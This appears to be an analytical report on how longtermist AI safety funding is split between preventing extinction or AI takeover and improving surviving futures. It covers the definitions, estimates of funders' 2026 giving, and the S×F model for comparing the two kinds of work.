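# Dividing longtermist AI funding between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which we survive

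## What are the two kinds of work, and where does the line between them fall?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument is that if civilisation lasts, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so a small but lasting effect on their lives could matter more than a large effect on people alive today. Longtermist donors have funded work on engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They increasingly fund work on artificial intelligence because many of them expect AI systems to surpass human abilities and shape whatever comes after.

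These donors have mostly tried to prevent existential catastrophe, an event that destroys nearly all the value the long-run future could have had. Extinction is the clearest example. AI takeover, in which humans permanently lose control to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, is a less clear one because the systems could leave people alive.

Survival work aims to prevent extinction and AI takeover. A typical grant pays for alignment research, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Better-futures work aims to raise the value of the future if humanity avoids both disasters. A grant might pay lawyers and philosophers to work out what rights to give digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated minds that might have morally relevant experiences or interests. Alignment research could help keep humans alive and in charge after advanced AI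 arrives, but it would not by itself stop them from running their economy for a million years on the labour of digital minds they mistreat.

### The older distinction

The argument for putting survival first goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom estimated there that, even on conservative assumptions, each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. He concluded that whether we settle it matters far more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now could shift the date by only years or decades. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, and a utilitarian could reduce her ethics to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" His later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global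 Priority*, recommended a rule of thumb to the same effect, called maxipok. He defined existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential.

About a decade later Nick Beckstead, also at Oxford, pointed out that the size of the future shows that long-run effects swamp short-run ones, but not that preventing catastrophe is the best way to have long-run effects. He rewrote the last steps of the argument to concern our "development trajectory", the broad course that civilisation takes over time, and noted that astronomical waste might lie in the quality of future lives as well as in their number. On this account, averting extinction is one trajectory change among many. Later usage is narrower. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the term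 only to improvements that come about by some means other than preventing existential catastrophe, which is close to what better-futures work means now. The second half of Bostrom's definition already covers some of the changes Beckstead had in mind, since a civilisation stuck forever at a tiny fraction of its potential has suffered a drastic loss. How many it covers depends on how large a loss must be to count as drastic.

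### Surviving and Flourishing

The current version of the distinction comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at the research institute Forethought. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) divided attempts to improve the future into Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we avoid them. He measured Surviving by S, the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century, and Flourishing by F, the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the best feasible future. The value of the future as a whole is approximately S times F.

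Where the line falls then depends on what "roughly zero" includes. MacAskill and Philip Trammell discuss this choice in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essays, where they stipulate that the total extinction of Earth-originating life has a value of zero. Suppose that only futures worth exactly zero counted as failures to survive. AI systems that seized control would go on to build something, and on many moral views its value is very unlikely to be exactly zero. Preventing takeover would then fall under Flourishing, as would, arguably, almost everything longtermists currently do, so the division would not help anyone choose between grants.

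So MacAskill and Trammell raise the threshold slightly. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well you think things could go, and set its value at 100%. Humanity fails to survive, in their sense, if something happens by 2100 that essentially guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The classic takeover story, in which a superintelligent system fills the universe with paperclips or something equally pointless, falls below the threshold. They think this matches how people already use "existential catastrophe". In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the Forethought newsletter post announcing the series, MacAskill explained more simply that extinction by a biological catastrophe counts as not surviving, and so does disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence that leaves humans alive.

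MacAskill (2025) concedes in a footnote to *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series, that the threshold has awkward results. Whether a takeover counts as a failure to survive depends on what the victors do afterwards. If AI systems took over and built a civilisation worth 1% of the best feasible future, humanity would count as having survived, with a low F. Similarly, some human coups would count as failures to survive and others as poor futures. He considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but rejected the idea because the boundary of "human-controlled" is blurry, futures outside human control are not all worth zero, and he thinks some people should be trying to improve those futures.

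The possibility of aliens complicates the distinction further. If other civilisations would have put distant galaxies to good use, then AI systems that spread worthless structures across those galaxies leave the universe worse off than if nothing had spread from Earth. That outcome technically counts as survival, because its value is well below zero rather than near it. MacAskill and Trammell write that they do not mean to argue for Flourishing by reclassifying attempts to prevent takeover, so where aliens matter they move the zero point to a universe overrun by non-sentient AI systems with some valueless goal. That seems the honest choice, since the case for better-futures work would otherwise succeed by counting most survival projects as better-futures work.

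### A second line

Five months before the essays came out, the Effective Altruism Forum, the main online meeting place for people who try to give and work as effectively as possible, ran a debate on nearly the same question but drew the line quite differently. In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, Tremlett (2025) asked users to debate the statement that, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. A footnote defined "our" as all Earth-originating intelligent life. Permanent dictatorship and futures full of suffering therefore fell on the "value" side. So did a future in which conscious AI systems kill every human and then live good lives. Tremlett called this a feature of the definition.

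Human extinction means that nobody in the human lineage remains, including any post-human descendants or uploaded minds, while total extinction means that no intelligent life originating on Earth remains. Human extinction can happen without total extinction, because AI systems might survive or another species might evolve to take our place. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that nonhuman life would eventually develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. A pandemic that killed every person but spared other animals would therefore be a human extinction, but quite possibly not a total one.

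AI takeover is even further from total extinction. In the comments on Tremlett's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that takeover by misaligned AI has about a one-in-three chance of killing basically all humans within a hundred years. Even if it did, the AI systems, which originated on Earth, would remain. Alignment research therefore changes who controls the future and what they do with it, but hardly changes whether intelligent life exists to control it. As the debate draws the line, most alignment work counts as improving the future, as do space governance and work on the rights of digital minds.

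Greenblatt asked what Tremlett's definition implied for a takeover in which the AI systems have worthless preferences but keep most humans alive out of a little kindness. Tremlett replied that he was not sure whether to count takeover as extinction or as a worse future. Greenblatt's ranking of outcomes shows why it is hard to divide them with a single line. He considered misaligned takeover worse than the complete destruction of life on Earth, provided that aliens exist who might use the space better. Someone who shares that ranking has a stronger reason to prevent takeover than to prevent extinction, and would have to vote for "increasing the value of futures" to express that priority.

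Another commenter, Dan Keys, doubted that the two goals need different projects. A serious car crash is worth avoiding both because it could kill you and because it could leave you with terrible injuries, and nobody budgets for the two separately. Preventing takeover may be similar. Tremlett replied that people should vote according to why they value preventing takeover. Those who value it mainly because it prevents extinction should vote for preventing extinction, and those who value it mainly because humans then govern themselves should vote for improving futures. This rule works for a poll but less well for classifying grants, because two donors could fund the same laboratory for different reasons and record the gift under different categories.

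Some projects fall on both sides of either line. One example is work on AI character, the personality and values that companies train into their models. MacAskill told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that he sees most of its near-term impact in how it affects things like the concentration of power and how people reflect on big decisions. He added that the character of superintelligence matters in the longer run. A model with decent values might be less likely to seize power, and it might also give better advice to people in power.

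### Which line to use

From here on, "survival work" means work to prevent extinction or AI takeover. This follows the everyday version of MacAskill's distinction, with one simplification. All work to prevent takeover counts, whether or not the AI systems would have gone on to make something worthwhile, because a grantmaker can tell what a project is trying to prevent, but not what would have followed a takeover. Better-futures work includes efforts to prevent a human dictatorship and to improve what happens after an AI takeover, though work on the aftermath assumes that survival work has failed.

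The choice of line greatly affects any claim about proportions. A funder might spend $70 million on alignment research, $20 million on defences against extinction-level pandemics and $10 million on the rights of digital minds. On the line used here, 90% of that money is survival work. On the debate's line, alignment research counts as improving futures, so survival work falls to 20% at most, and even that is doubtful if another species would rebuild civilisation after us.

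Estimates of risk shift in the same way. Forethought's newsletter post gives about 4% for extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records. It also gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for existential risk of every kind this century. Part of the gap may be real disagreement, but part of it is that Ord was answering a broader question. When readers questioned MacAskill's numbers in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* on the forum LessWrong, he put the chance of failing to survive at a little below 20%. He stressed that this figure includes getting locked into near-worthless futures, "not just extinction".

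### Viatopia, and some misreadings

MacAskill thinks we should act as though we have almost no idea which future better-futures work should aim for. He proposes aiming instead for viatopia, his term for a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. (In his essays with Fin Moorhouse, near-best means at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future.) In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants from life but can tell that a good education will keep her options open. One proposal for what viatopia might look like is the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a good future would be. He and Ord had promoted that idea earlier.

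MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. Utopians pick an ideal society and aim for it, but from Plato's *Republic* onwards their designs have tended to look dystopian to later readers. Protopians fix the most urgent problem and then the next. Their name comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, though Karl Popper had earlier called the same attitude piecemeal engineering. MacAskill objects that the arrival of superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that fixing them one by one gives no way to rank them. For example, it gives no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Viatopia is meant to provide the ranking by favouring whatever leaves society better able to steer.

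His provisional list of what that takes includes material abundance, the ability to coordinate and avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, and institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Few people would object to any item, but some can easily conflict, such as stability and openness, and the list gives a funder no way to decide how much of one to give up for another. It does show that the two kinds of work have compatible goals, because a society at high risk of extinction or takeover is not a viatopia.

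A donor can take better-futures work seriously without being a consequentialist, someone who believes that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. MacAskill claims only that long-run outcomes are one thing that matters. He allows for special obligations to people alive today, which he notes generally favour survival work. A parent might therefore accept his whole argument about the long run and still give to pandemic defence for her children's sake. A donor also does not need to be a moral realist, someone who believes there are objective facts about value. Where the essays refer to the correct moral view, an antirealist can substitute the preferences she would have after ideal reflection.

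Flourishing also includes work against s-risks, the risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, and MacAskill accepts that this work could be the top priority under some values. His own essays mostly concern making good futures better. In draft work, he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of comparable goods. He still suspects, though he is "far from certain", that improving good futures is generally the higher priority, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate horrors and because people who work on s-risks have struggled to find tractable ways to reduce them.

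## How much money goes to each kind of work?

No large AI safety funder appears to publish how it divides its giving between survival work and better-futures work. Funders sort their grants by subject or method, such as technical research, field-building or biosecurity, and a field-building grant might train people for either kind of work. Forethought comes closest to stating a split, as its staff write on its *Donate* page that most explicitly longtermist work to date has focused on avoiding existential catastrophe. But they are raising money for better-futures work, and they give no figures, so "most" could mean 60% or 99%.

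To find how much money goes to improving the futures in which we survive, it makes more sense to start with each funder's total and look for the better-futures money inside it than to start with a database of grants. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, launched one such database, Trace, in August 2026. It held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at launch, according to *Announcing Trace*, and had reached $3.5 billion by November. Visitors can sort the grants by cause area, but Manifund (2026) cautions that AI systems assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses about funders who do not report. One such funder is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which moves money quickly into urgent gaps. Manifund estimates that the fund has given $47 million in all, but can itemise only 9% of that, so the rest cannot be sorted by cause.

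### What the funders give

The fullest list of funding totals is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. For funders that also support other causes, Manifund's staff try to count only the AI safety money. Their figures are below, with the six smallest funders combined.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Coefficient's own statement |
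| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Macroscopic's stated ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Published results of its main 2026 round |
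| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M | Mostly estimates and extrapolations |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1.85B** | Simple addition |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives mainly on behalf of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. It accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so its figure matters most. Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one for navigating transformative AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million). The second fund's grants may not all concern AI. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this grantmaking reports a lower figure for 2025, $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building,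 up from $168 million in 2024, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Some of these commitments cover several years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Part of the billion dollars committed in 2026 will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later. The size of the increase seems to have surprised even Coefficient Giving. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could absorb more money later.

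The other large figures are less reliable. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors and runs its own funds. In an earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin, Manifund's staff expected Longview to move $350 million in 2026. They had doubled the six-month rise in a running total on Longview's website, which was about $177 million. They now use $200 million, which is too low if the rise was mostly AI money. The 2025 figure has a similar problem. A Longview employee put it at "over $60M", while a later job posting said over $75 million, but the job posting's total covers all of Longview's causes.

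In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, reported that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". Manifund extrapolated from that figure, but by November the foundation had still not published a list of the grants. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, had raised over $60 million by August and planned to reach about $100 million, but money raised by December may not become grants until the following year.

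SFF's figure is the firmest, although it has changed too. SFF organises grant rounds, until recently for a single donor, the investor Jaan Tallinn. It expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million but ended up recommending $63 million, of which $29 million came from a second donor, Moskovitz. He has also pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that uses a similar procedure, and Tallinn has pledged $10 million. Some rows in the table therefore share the same donors.

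It also counts some dollars twice. Coefficient has given $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants and is one of the six smaller funders. The Tactical Opportunities Fund also makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund's staff do not think the overlap changes the overall picture. Rounding the 2026 total down to $1.8 billion allows about $50 million for this double counting.

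The total leaves out companies and governments. Nvidia, for example, has committed computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The total also leaves out biosecurity, where Coefficient's giving rose from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by September 2026. Most of that is presumably survival work, so including it would lower the better-futures share.

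### Looking inside one funder's grants

SFF publishes its recommendations grant by grant. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum read the websites of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended in 2025 and assigned each to one or two cause areas, based only on its work from the previous two years. Organisations that clearly work mainly on AI received $28.2 million. Adding the full grant of every organisation that does some AI work raises this to $30.6 million. The midpoint, $29.4 million, is 86% of the round's total of about $34.3 million. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million by the same method. Most of the rest went to a mix of causes including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics research.

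The compiler acknowledges that the classification is rough, but even the extreme estimates put AI's share between 82% and 89%. The classification has a single category for AI, so it doesn't show how much of the AI money was for preventing extinction. That category would include both a grant to study the rights of digital minds and a grant to build an off-switch for data centres.

Tallinn's stated priorities give some idea of how the money is divided. Many of the priorities Manifund lists are ways of restricting AI, such as speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. A second, constructive list includes safety specifications, controls built into hardware, AI for healthcare and "positive moralities". The last sounds like better-futures work. The rest is mostly survival work or ordinary near-term benefit, and Manifund says most SFF grants go to reducing existential risk from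 AI.

The names of SFF's 2026 tracks (Main, Freedom and Fairness) are probably a poor guide to what the grantees do. The Freedom track recommended $31.2 million, against a forecast of $2–4 million, and the Fairness track recommended $8.0 million. Freedom and fairness are both things one might want in a surviving civilisation, but if all of that were better-futures money, it would make up 62% of the round, which is very hard to reconcile with a fund that mostly tries to reduce existential risk. SFF also added smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2–4 million each, but had not published their results by November.

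### Money that is clearly for better futures

Forethought, the organisation most closely identified with better-futures work, is small. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget for 2026 of $4.1 million, enough for about 13 full-time staff, and an expanded budget of $5.1 million, enough for 16. Forethought asked donors for $3.9 million, which would fund the expanded version until June 2027. Redwood Research's new grant alone is worth at least $35 million a year, more than eight times Forethought's baseline budget.

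Even at Forethought, not all of the budget goes to better-futures work. Its fundraiser lists five likely research topics for 2026: AI character, coups that use AI, follow-up to the *Better Futures* essays, making deals with AI systems, and space governance. The deals are meant to make a takeover by misaligned AI less likely, so research on them is survival work. Work on coups, which aims to prevent a human dictatorship, counts as better-futures work under the definition used here.

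Most large funders have not directly funded work on better futures. Forethought, the best-known organisation doing this work, reports on its Manifund page that it raised $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions. Coefficient and Longview have both evaluated Forethought and recommend it to donors in their networks. But Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who gave to Forethought through Manifund, commented on the page that Coefficient could not fund it directly and that large donors seemed unlikely to fill the gap. Forethought's leadership has said that the organisation does not currently fit Good Ventures' preferences. The largest source of AI safety money is therefore mostly closed to Forethought.

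Donors with small budgets and more freedom have treated it differently. Manifund gives money to experts, called regrantors, to distribute as they see fit. In Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, the largest grant listed for the 2025 cycle is $200,000 to Forethought, about a tenth of the $2 million regrantors distributed in that cycle. This is one grant in a tiny programme, so it is weak evidence of what larger donors would do with the same freedom.

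Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* pays for research and public education on digital minds. Longview has not published the fund's size. It once advertised about $2.5 million in projects that it had vetted but could not yet fund, but that figure is its shortfall at the time, not a year's giving. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million for applied projects and research fellowships at $55,000 to $150,000 a year, but it did not give an overall budget either.

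That request names the small number of people working on digital minds as the main bottleneck, so a large hidden budget is unlikely. The think tank Rethink Priorities also studies digital minds. Its *2025 results* lists this research among the organisation's goals for 2026, within a core budget of $7.5 million, but does not break that budget down. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also hired people to work on digital minds, but their salaries are not philanthropy.

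Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, could provide more better-futures funding than all of these combined. Manifund lists Macroscopic's AI priorities as AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and preventing misuse. AI welfare is better-futures work, and research on cooperation mostly is too, because conflict between powerful AI systems could cause great suffering in a future that humanity survives. But Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and a programme on reason and democracy. Its ceiling of $100 million covers all of its work, and Macroscopic does not publish how much goes to each area.

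Coefficient Giving reports no total for digital minds or for work against AI-enabled power grabs in its September update or annual letter. The four AI safety grants it describes in the update come to at least $308 million. Three of them fund work on survival: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research; more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The fourth, $68 million for Epoch AI, is harder to classify because better information about AI progress could help with either aim. None of the four is mainly for improving the futures in which we survive. Smaller grants could be, but it would take a great many to shift the proportions of a billion-dollar budget.

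### Three estimates for 2026

The share of the $1.8 billion that goes to better futures depends on which work counts as improving them. The figures below are this report's own estimates, and several of the inputs are guesses.

Under a narrow rule, a project counts as improving the future only if it has little point unless humanity survives. That covers work on the welfare and rights of digital minds, research on what a good future would be, and space governance. It excludes anything that donors might equally fund as protection against catastrophe.

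The middle rule uses the distinction from the previous section. It adds work to prevent human dictatorship, work on AI character, and research on cooperation between AI systems.

A broad rule also counts half of the money for anything other than technical research as spending on improving the future. That work could lead to better-informed governments and more people who understand AI, which might help both to improve the future and to prevent takeover.

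| Source of money ($M) | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longview's digital minds grants | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rethink Priorities' digital minds research | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Macroscopic | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Allowance for Coefficient and SFF | 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Half of other non-technical money | 0 | 0 | 400.0 |
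| **Total** | **29.1** | **64.7** | **464.7** |
| **Share of $1.8 billion** | **1.6%** | **3.6%** | **26%** |

The calculation divides Forethought's $4.1 million baseline equally among its five topics. The narrow rule counts two of them (*Better Futures* and space governance), and the other rules count all except deals with AI systems. The $5 million for Longview is based on ten applied grants of about $320,000 each, the geometric mean of the ends of its advertised range, and twenty fellowships of $100,000 each. The numbers of grants and fellowships are invented. The calculation counts a third of Rethink Priorities' core budget, which is also a guess.

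The calculation splits Macroscopic's $100 million equally among the five areas that Manifund lists, so it assigns $20 million each to AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a new German programme and one of the six smaller funders, expects to give about $10 million a year across six areas. Two of these, the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on people, count only under the middle rule and broader ones. The allowance covers better-futures projects that Coefficient and SFF have not itemised, and assumes that these receive 1% of the two funders' money.

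The $400 million in the broad column is an estimate based on how Coefficient Giving divides its own funding. Coefficient reports that its technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, or 45% of the $351 million for its whole AI portfolio. The other 55% went to security and field-building. Applying that share to the $1.45 billion from funders other than the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic gives about $800 million, and the broad column counts half of that. This is generous, because many field-building grants train people specifically for alignment research. Including security work is even more generous, because much of it is meant to stop AI systems from escaping or attackers from stealing them.

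The narrow estimate could easily be too high. More than two-thirds of it is Macroscopic's assumed $20 million for AI welfare, which is a lot for a field that Longview considers short of people. If the true figure were $5 million, the narrow share would fall to 0.8%.

The middle estimate would fall to 1.9% if Macroscopic gave only $10 million to AI welfare and cooperation together, and rise to 6.0% if 5% of the money from Coefficient and SFF went to better futures rather than 1%. Changing the total makes less difference. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation, whose donors need not be longtermists, raises the estimate to 4.2%, and using the old $350 million forecast for Longview lowers it to 3.3%. A range of 2% to 6% seems reasonable. Most of the uncertainty comes from two funders that could resolve it by publishing a breakdown.

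The remaining 94–98% is not all survival work. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes the effects of AI on young people, Macroscopic's ceiling includes animal welfare, and much field-building money has no single purpose. But the two largest grants that Coefficient describes, to Resolution and Redwood Research, are both for technical safety, and together they are more than three times the middle estimate for all better-futures work. Survival work therefore very probably receives far more money than better-futures work.

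By a rough estimate, better-futures work received $20.6 million in 2025, or 3.6% of the $566 million total, not counting any money for digital minds at Longview or Rethink Priorities. The estimate adds two-fifths of Macroscopic's $30 million ($12 million), four-fifths of the $5.2 million that Forethought raised in a year ($4.2 million), and 1% of the money from Coefficient and SFF ($4.4 million). This matches the 2026 share, but the match is weak evidence that the share has stayed the same, because both calculations use the same guesses about Macroscopic and Coefficient. The growth in the total is much better documented. If the share did hold steady while the total tripled, better-futures funding rose by about $40 million and all other funding by more than $1 billion.

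Preventing extinction receives so much more money than improving futures that moving a small share of it would greatly increase better-futures funding. One percentage point of the 2026 total is $18 million, more than four times Forethought's baseline budget. Doubling better-futures funding under the middle rule would take about $65 million, less than half of what Coefficient committed to Resolution in a single grant.

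## Why would improving a surviving future count for more than securing survival?

Funders could double better-futures work with a small share of their money, but to justify doing so they would need to think that improving a surviving future does at least as much good as making survival more likely. MacAskill and Trammell compare the two in Forethought's *Supplement* by treating the value of the future as S times F, where S is the chance that we survive and F is the value of the future if we do.

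### How the model works

The product comes from splitting the future into two cases. With probability S humanity survives, and the future is worth F on average, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. With probability 1 − S humanity fails to survive, and the future is worth about zero by definition. The expected value is therefore

S × F + (1 − S) × 0 = S × F.

Suppose that we have an 80% chance of surviving and that a future in which we survive would, on average, be 10% as good as the best feasible one. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own view. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible value. Eliminating all risk of failing to survive would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Guaranteeing that any surviving future is as good as feasible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the average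 value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk altogether, because 80% of 12.5% is also 10%.

In general, solving survival adds F(1 − S) and solving flourishing adds S(1 − F), so the ratio between them is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

The ratio is above 1 when S is greater than F and below 1 when S is smaller. The first four rows below are MacAskill and Trammell's cases, and the last three apply the same formula to people with other views.

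| S | F | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and settle on something of the order of 100.

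When the essays came out, the alignment researcher Seth Herd objected that it was wildly optimistic to think we are near the ceiling on survival, given how hard it may be to align superhuman AI. Ben West, another commenter, replied that MacAskill only needs us to be nearer the ceiling on survival than on flourishing. West's point follows from the formula. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving, but shares MacAskill's view that F is 0.1, still gets a ratio of 2.25. The ratio falls to 0.25 if they instead think a surviving future would be half as good as the best one. In Forethought's launch post, MacAskill warned that his argument fails for people with a very high "p(doom)", but this is true only if their S is lower than their F.

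Optimists about survival can also reject the argument if they are even more optimistic about what follows. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later paper from Forethought, accepts that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense in the extreme case where every likely future is either extremely good or close to worthless. The near-worthless futures would then count as failures to survive, so F would be close to 1 and there would be almost nothing to gain by raising it.

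The model leaves out catastrophes after this century. To include them, the product would need a third factor, the probability that a civilisation that survives this century also survives later ones. MacAskill and Trammell assume that we can't affect that probability, so it multiplies the value of every option equally and doesn't change the comparison. A commenter, JackM, objected that longtermists need existential security, a lasting fall in risk to very low levels, which is much harder to achieve than survival to 2100. MacAskill answered that high later risk lowers the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If half of the civilisations that survive this century died out soon afterwards, both gains in the example would halve and the ratio would still be 36. He added that work to reduce later risk, for example by making human decisions wiser, would probably resemble better-futures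 work anyway. Another commenter pointed out that settling other planets is a possible exception, since it could protect civilisation without making human decisions wiser.

MacAskill and Trammell also think the usual numbers understate the ratio, because aliens might use the galaxies if we did not. They put the chance that aliens would settle our corner of the universe at about even. Suppose that aliens would, in expectation, use half of the resources we would have used, would use them as well as we would, and would share them evenly with us if we met. Some of what our civilisation achieves would then only replace what the aliens would have done. If F is 0.1, that part is worth 0.025, and subtracting it from both the expected future and the best one lowers F to about 0.077. This raises the ratio from 36 to 48, a small change compared with the uncertainty about F.

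### From the size of the problem to the next dollar

No donor can solve either problem outright. If a project changes S by a small amount dS and F by a small amount dF, the value of the future changes by about

F·dS + S·dF.

In the example, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, because the future it makes more likely is only 10% as good as it could be. Raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is eight times as much. But equal proportional gains are worth the same. A 10% rise in S takes it from 0.8 to 0.88, and a 10% rise in F takes it from 0.1 to 0.11. Either one brings the value of the future to 0.088.

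Better-futures work therefore looks 36 times as good as survival work if each closes the same fraction of the gap to its ceiling, eight times as good if each adds one percentage point, and no better if each raises its current level by 10%. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the first comparison, which fits a common method in effective altruism of comparing problems by multiplying their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is the good done by closing a given fraction of the gap. The other two factors together measure what fraction an extra dollar would close, which can be almost none even for a big problem.

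For instance, suppose that $100 million of survival work would eliminate a thousandth of the remaining risk, raising S by 0.02 percentage points. To do as much good, $100 million of better-futures work would have to raise F by 0.0025 percentage points, or one part in 36,000 of the gap between F and its ceiling. Nobody has measured what $100 million does to either number. If it raised F by only 0.001 percentage points, survival work would do more good, even though flourishing is a problem 36 times larger.

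MacAskill and Trammell guess that better-futures work is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival work and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, this leaves better-futures work with its hundredfold advantage in scale, or anything from 10 to 1,000 times if the two guesses fall at opposite ends of their ranges. Yet they conclude only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority as Survival", so they evidently don't put much trust in the multiplication. That caution seems right, because they call tractability the least certain of the three factors, and any error in it changes the result by the same proportion.

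### Which worlds does survival work save?

Multiplying S by F to value survival work assumes that a world that needed saving would have as good a future as any other. Trammell (2018) questions this assumption in *Which World Gets Saved*. He points out that we don't know whether violence will keep declining until wars stop or whether human anger will always cause more of them. An asteroid is equally likely to hit a peaceful world or a violent one, so deflecting it saves an average world. But preventing nuclear war mostly saves violent worlds, because peaceful ones seldom need it. If violent worlds go on to have terrible futures, saving them might do harm.

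MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The average risk is 20% and the average F is 10%, as before. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened had we not prevented it. The probability that the world is badly run rises from 50% to 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%. The expected F of the world we saved is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so saving it was worth only about a fifth of what the 10% average implied.

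The size of this penalty depends on how much a project lowers the risk in each state. MacAskill and Trammell's calculation implies that the project cuts risk by the same proportion in both states, so nearly all of the reduction occurs in the high-risk state. The table shows four ways to reduce the average risk in their example by one percentage point. Each would be worth 0.001 on the simple model.

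| Where the project works | Fall in risk, badly run | Fall in risk, well run | Value | Compared with the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the badly-run state | 2 points | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 times |
| In proportion to the risk | 1.9 points | 0.1 points | 0.00019 | 0.19 times |
| Equally in both | 1 point | 1 point | 0.001 | 1 times |
| Only in the well-run state | 0 | 2 points | 0.0019 | 1.9 times |

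A safety technique that only careful governments or companies would use might belong near the bottom of the table, while a way to stop reckless ones in an emergency belongs near the top.

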